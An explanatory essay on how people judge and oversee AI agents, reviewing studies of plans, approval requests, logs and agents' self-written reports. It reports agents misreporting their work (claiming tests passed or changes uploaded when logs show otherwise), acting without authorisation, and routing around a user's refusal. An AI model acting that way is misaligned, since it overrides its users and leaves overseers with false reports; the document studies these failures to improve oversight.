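A description of a language model's purpose can be very short. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) tested messages that presented these models as machines, tools or companions. The companion message changed the mental capacities that people attributed to the models. The study also measured reliance in a question-answering task, where the effects were more nuanced.

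Some AI companies publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI has a Model Spec for its own. These documents cover topics such as how honest the models should be, what they should refuse to do, and how they should handle conflicting instructions from users and the businesses that deploy them. They explain purpose in both senses, because they cover intended conduct and the values behind it.

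Unlike a general promise of goodwill, such a document contains some provisions specific enough to test. If a company says that its model should correct users' false beliefs, a tester can write 200 questions that each contain a false belief and count the corrections. If the model makes 170, it follows the provision 85 per cent of the time on questions of that kind. Someone who took the document as a description of how the model behaves would expect 100 per cent and over-trust the model by 15 percentage points.

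The bank's customers would also need to know how the bank has set up its assistant. A model developer's document can describe how the model should treat a business's instructions in general, but not this bank's instructions or how well the assistant handles questions about pensions.

Publishing a document that describes how a model should behave can't help people tell whether the model follows it. Suppose one version of a model corrects 95 per cent of false beliefs and the next corrects 60 per cent, while the document stays the same. Customers who read only the document have the same reason to trust both versions. They need the two percentages to know that they should check the second version's answers more often.

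## Explaining agents that act on a person's behalf

Agents based on language models now send messages, edit files and buy things for their users, which changes what users have to judge. A bank customer who doubts an assistant's recommendation can ignore it, but if the assistant has already moved the money, it is too late to stop the transfer.

Users judge whether advice is right, but when an agent acts for them, they also have to judge whether it should take the action at all. An agent can write an accurate, polite email that its user never wanted to send. The acceptance table doesn't cover this case because it only sorts advice into right and wrong. Some errors also can't be undone, such as sending the wrong email or booking the wrong non-refundable room. And an agent may take so many steps that watching them all would take the user as long as doing the work.

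Suppose a traveller asks an agent to arrange a trip to a conference in Lisbon. She wants return flights and a hotel near the venue with free cancellation, for no more than £700 in total. The agent can explain itself at four points.

| Point | What the traveller sees | Bases of trust | What she can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | "I'll compare flights, book the cheapest, then book a hotel with free cancellation." | Process, and purpose in the sense of the goals the agent is pursuing | Everything |
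| Approval request | "Pay £380 for this hotel room?" | Purpose (whether the action serves her goals), and process if the agent gives reasons | The next action |
| Live record | Each page the agent opens and each form it fills in | Process, and performance so far | The remaining steps |
| Final report | "I've booked your flights and hotel." | Performance, and process if it describes the steps | Only what she can cancel |

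None of these shows how often the agent's bookings turn out well. She needs a track record for that, or an estimate of how likely the whole run is to succeed.

People who use agents at work already step in at similar points. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers. The developers set limits for their software agents in advance, planned with them, monitored them live and reviewed the finished work.

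### Plans that look right

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested how well people judge an agent's plans. Each of the 248 participants did six everyday tasks in a simulated environment with an agent based on GPT-3.5, a model much less capable than current ones. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct or approve each action, some could do both, and some could do neither.

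Participants said whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. The table shows the answers of the group that could not change anything, along with the researchers' rating of each plan and how often the agent succeeded.

| Task | Plan rating (out of 5) | Participants who trusted the plan | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card debt | 3 | 79% | 78% |
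| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Trust had very poor resolution, staying between 79 and 94 per cent while success ranged from 0 to 98 per cent. The plan for the currency task put both exchanges into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one. A reader who did not know about this limit would find nothing wrong with the plan.

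The trip to Japan failed for a different reason. The plan was good, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not fit the request when carrying it out. Previewing the plan could not have revealed this. Across the experiment, the agent succeeded in 59 per cent of cases with a middling plan and 67 per cent with a top-rated one. When it failed despite a top-rated plan, it had nearly always filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action.

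This also complicates the measure of calibration used by He and colleagues, who counted trust in a plan as calibrated if people trusted a top-rated plan or distrusted any other. By that measure, 81 per cent of the group in the table had calibrated trust in the plan for Japan, even though the agent nearly always failed at that task. Only 21 per cent had calibrated trust in the plan for the credit card payment, which the agent usually completed successfully.

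Letting people take part did not make their trust better calibrated, though it did help with some tasks. Editing the plan raised success on the currency task from zero to between 10 and 13 per cent, and checking each action raised success on the trip to Japan from 6 to 23 per cent. But people who edited the good plan for setting alarms often made it worse. Overall, the agent succeeded 56 per cent of the time when people controlled both stages and 54 per cent when they controlled neither. Taking part also required more effort and lowered people's confidence.

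A plan that is a poor explanation may still be useful as an instruction. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites using four strategies. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's ability to correct such actions to the same extent. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement.

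### Good work without permission

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied how people react when an agent acts without checking first. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. They completed five tasks and rated each one on scales from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
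|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student, and all 20 students objected. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have let them review it first. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, which people feel when an agent goes beyond what they would have authorised, even if it does the work well. It also appeared in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them.

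The students' trust clearly had some functional specificity. The study did not measure whether the agent was less reliable with email, so it cannot show that their trust was calibrated. The email also received the lowest rating for success, and everyone did the tasks in the same order, either of which may explain some of the drop in trust.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, rather than simply when the stakes are high. They cite the assignment check, which had the highest stakes but did not lower trust. However, the agent advised students about the assignment and never submitted it, so the comparison is partly between acting and advising.

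Acting without permission can lower trust even when the result is what the user wanted. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, examined agents that start work without a request. Thirty people read records of a simulated week and rated their trust on days 2, 4 and 7, imagining they were the user. In one record, the user told an agent to get confirmation before adding language review sessions to the calendar. The agent asked on day 2, but on day 4 it added a session without asking and reported it afterwards. The session did not clash with anything.

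On average, trust fell by 1.86 points out of 5 when an agent went from following the user's preference to ignoring it, and rose by only 1.27 points when the agent went back to following it. In records where the agent followed the preference, then ignored it, then followed it again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although people rated the final action as highly appropriate (4.71).

It is hard to say whether this loss of trust was excessive. The agent's results gave no reason to trust its ability less. But it had ignored a standing instruction on one of three occasions, which is good evidence about its process and should matter to a user who depends on being asked. A single trust rating cannot separate these two judgements. The participants were also reading about someone else's calendar, so the agent's actions did not affect them.

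People disliked unauthorised action more than unnecessary questions. In 68 per cent of comparisons where the user had asked for prior approval, participants preferred an agent that asked but left something out to one that did all the work without asking. In 85 per cent of comparisons where the user had fully delegated the task, participants chose the agent that did all the work but asked unnecessary questions. In simulations with nine language models, Oh and colleagues found that even the best model matched the user's preferred level of independence only 52 per cent of the time. A cautious designer might conclude that an agent should always ask.

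### Approval fatigue

An agent that always asks for approval creates approval fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them properly. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. Repeated approval may show habit or haste, so designers should not take it as a sign of growing trust.

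Some users turn the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, the prompt was uninformative. For example, it might show a command that runs a script, but not what the script would do to the user's files.

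*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that when developers reviewed code written by agents, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first tenth of their reviews and the last. The changes they reviewed did not get smaller, and approval of code written by people fell over the same period. The rise followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the date, so better agents probably do not explain it. Reviewers may have become fatigued, or they may have learned which tasks to give an agent, in which case more approval would be appropriate. To tell which, researchers would need to know whether reviewers also missed more faults.

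Fatigue can't be the only reason people approve bad requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who decided case by case approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40 per cent. Among the first 94 participants, those who wrote their own policies in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who decided case by case.

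Designers can reduce requests for confirmation by keeping them for actions that matter. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation when the next step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. In data from Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), only 1,148 of 355,942 actions by coding agents matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Asking only before those would mean one request in about 310 actions, or roughly one every five sessions. The pattern did not cover emails or purchases, so an agent that books travel would have to ask more often.

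*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes batch review for work that people can undo. The agent finishes a set of related changes and then shows them all together. This suits edits to a document, but it would come too late if the agent had booked a non-refundable hotel room.

Requests should also show an action's effects in combination with earlier actions. Suppose the traveller's agent has spent £290 on flights and £380 on a hotel, and asks, "Add travel insurance for £38?" The insurance would bring the total to £708, which is over her limit, but the request shows only the £38. A better request would include the new total. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) applies this idea to security with an approval screen that links each request to earlier actions and shows their combined consequences.

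Refusing an agent's request may not settle the matter. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents try to find another way after a refusal. If a traveller rejects insurance, the agent may look for a cheaper policy when she wanted none, so she needs to be able to say why she refused.

### Reading the record of steps

A live record could reveal errors that a plan cannot, such as the wrong itinerary for Japan. But people who delegate work usually want to do something else in the meantime, so they often read the record afterwards.

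*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that displays its plan, a description of each action, and screenshots. In the first study, participants asked it how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had guessed the child's price because it could not find it, and only three participants noticed. Another participant, who was ordering food, read in the log that the agent had put three items in the basket and believed it, although the basket contained two.

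The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52 per cent with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. These figures are rough because each format was used with different tasks. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable.

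Process information at this level of detail can hide a mistake. "Visited the aquarium's website, found the prices, compared the totals" describes a sensible method whether or not the agent found the child's price. The list of assumptions is also process information, but it shows the user where the method might have failed.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate overall. When they missed an error, they were more confident than people using the old interface that the agent was right.

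Users who do more to check an agent's work do not necessarily check it better. Unlike the complacent participants in the flight simulations, the 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) were looking for problems. They ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed the same across tasks, although the number of defects they found varied greatly.

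### Reports that agents write about themselves

Many users read only the final report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these reports with what coding agents had done, using 5,851 sessions that developers recorded in their own projects. Each session could leave three records: the plan the agent stated, the report it wrote at the end, and a log of its actions. The surrounding software, not the agent, writes the log.

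The reports mentioned 9.4 per cent of the actions on average. A summary has to leave things out, and a typical session had 59 actions but only four claims in its report. Which actions a report omits matters more than how many. Some reports stated a result when the log contained no action that would have established it. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log showed that it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another reported that it had uploaded its changes, but the log contained no upload.

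The study does not establish how common such false claims are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to match claims to actions, then checked 99 of its results by hand. The model had labeled 66 of the claims as supported by the log, but the human reader accepted only 36, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's overall rate.

They also tested whether reports drift towards the original plan. Agents left out 28 per cent of their planned steps on average. To measure drift, the researchers reduced each record to a sequence of action types and calculated:

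Drift = share of the report that matches the plan − share of the report that matches the log

Steps match only if they appear in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a test, but skips the test. If the report describes all three steps, it matches the plan completely and the log by two-thirds, so its drift is one-third. Across 2,327 sessions, drift was higher when agents had departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55.

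Part of this correlation follows from the formula. Drift can be positive only when the agent departs from its plan, because if the log contains every planned step in order, any part of the report that matches the plan also matches the log. The researchers showed that the lengths of the records do not explain the result, but they did not remove this built-in connection, so the evidence that reports leave out most actions is stronger than the evidence that they drift towards the plan.

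A report that doesn't match what the agent did undermines trust based on process, because it describes a process that did not take place. Suppose the travel agent compares several airlines on 80 trips out of 100 and books the first flight it finds on the other 20. If all 100 reports include "I compared prices", the traveller has the same reason to trust every booking and cannot tell which 20 to check. If she later discovers that one report is false, she also loses her reason to believe the 80 true ones.

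In their advice, Lee and See assumed that designers would decide what a display shows. But an agent's report comes from the same process as the behaviour it describes, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out. Like a reasoning trace, the report may be unfaithful. Its agreement with the agent's plan is weak evidence that the agent followed the plan, because the same model wrote both. Similarly, the plotted positions and the map display on the Royal Majesty both relied on one GPS receiver.

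### Linking each claim to a record

One remedy is to connect the report to evidence that the agent did not write. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on this subject and organises them around two ideas. Execution provenance is a map of a whole run, showing its documents, tool results, messages and actions, and how each led to others. Evidence tracing picks out the connections that show whether something supports or contradicts a claim.

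Something can influence an agent without supporting its conclusion. If a travel agent reads an advertisement for "the closest hotel to the venue" and books that hotel, the advertisement explains the booking but is poor evidence that the hotel is close. A route on a map would support the claim, even if the agent looked it up only after booking.

Software can link an agent's summary to records by splitting the summary into separate claims and looking for the logged action behind each one. It then attaches what that action returned, such as a receipt, and marks any claim that has no record. It should also list important actions that the summary leaves out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking a claim about a result to the action that verified it, so "all tests pass" would need a link to a test run.

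Suppose the traveller lets her agent make purchases without asking, and it finishes with this summary: "I compared prices and booked return flights for £290. Your hotel is a ten-minute walk from the venue, costs £380 and has free cancellation. The total is £670." The trip it describes meets every part of her request. From the text alone, she could detect only conflicts with what she already knows, such as a price above her limit, and there are none. The table shows what links to the records would add.

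| Claim | Linked record | What the traveller can detect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent compared prices | Searches on one airline's website | It did not consider other airlines |
| The flights cost £290 | The airline's receipt, with the right dates | The claim is true |
| The hotel is a ten-minute walk away | None | The agent never checked the distance |
| The hotel has free cancellation | The hotel's confirmation, marked "non-refundable" | The claim is false |
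| The total is £670 | Three card payments adding up to £708 | The agent also bought insurance for £38 and exceeded her limit |

She learns about the agent's performance from the receipts, and about its process from the search record and the missing distance check. She can now adjust her trust in particular functions. She has reason to keep trusting the agent with flight dates, but should check cancellation terms herself. The links arrive too late to save the £380, so an approval request that showed the hotel's terms before the agent paid would have helped her more.

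Like links to sources, records such as hotel confirmations help only people who open them. If the agent gets the cancellation terms wrong on ten trips out of 100 and always reports free cancellation, a traveller who reads only the summaries will catch none of the errors. One who opens half of the confirmations will catch about five. Software could compare the agent's claims with the records, but it might be too lenient. In the check by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, a language model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human reader found unsupported. Simple matching rules could not settle those claims, so software should do better with a receipt that clearly states the price.

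The quality of the record matters too. The agent wrote the log that misled the person ordering food, so a link to it would only have made the false claim look better supported. A receipt from the airline is stronger evidence because the agent did not produce it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that few of the systems they reviewed reported any protection against changes to their logs.

Even complete receipts do not reveal every choice the agent made. The traveller never said whether she would accept a flight with a six-hour stopover. If the agent assumed she would, the receipt will show the flight times but not that there was a decision to make. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether monitoring software can find important choices an agent did not mention to its user, together with the evidence for them.
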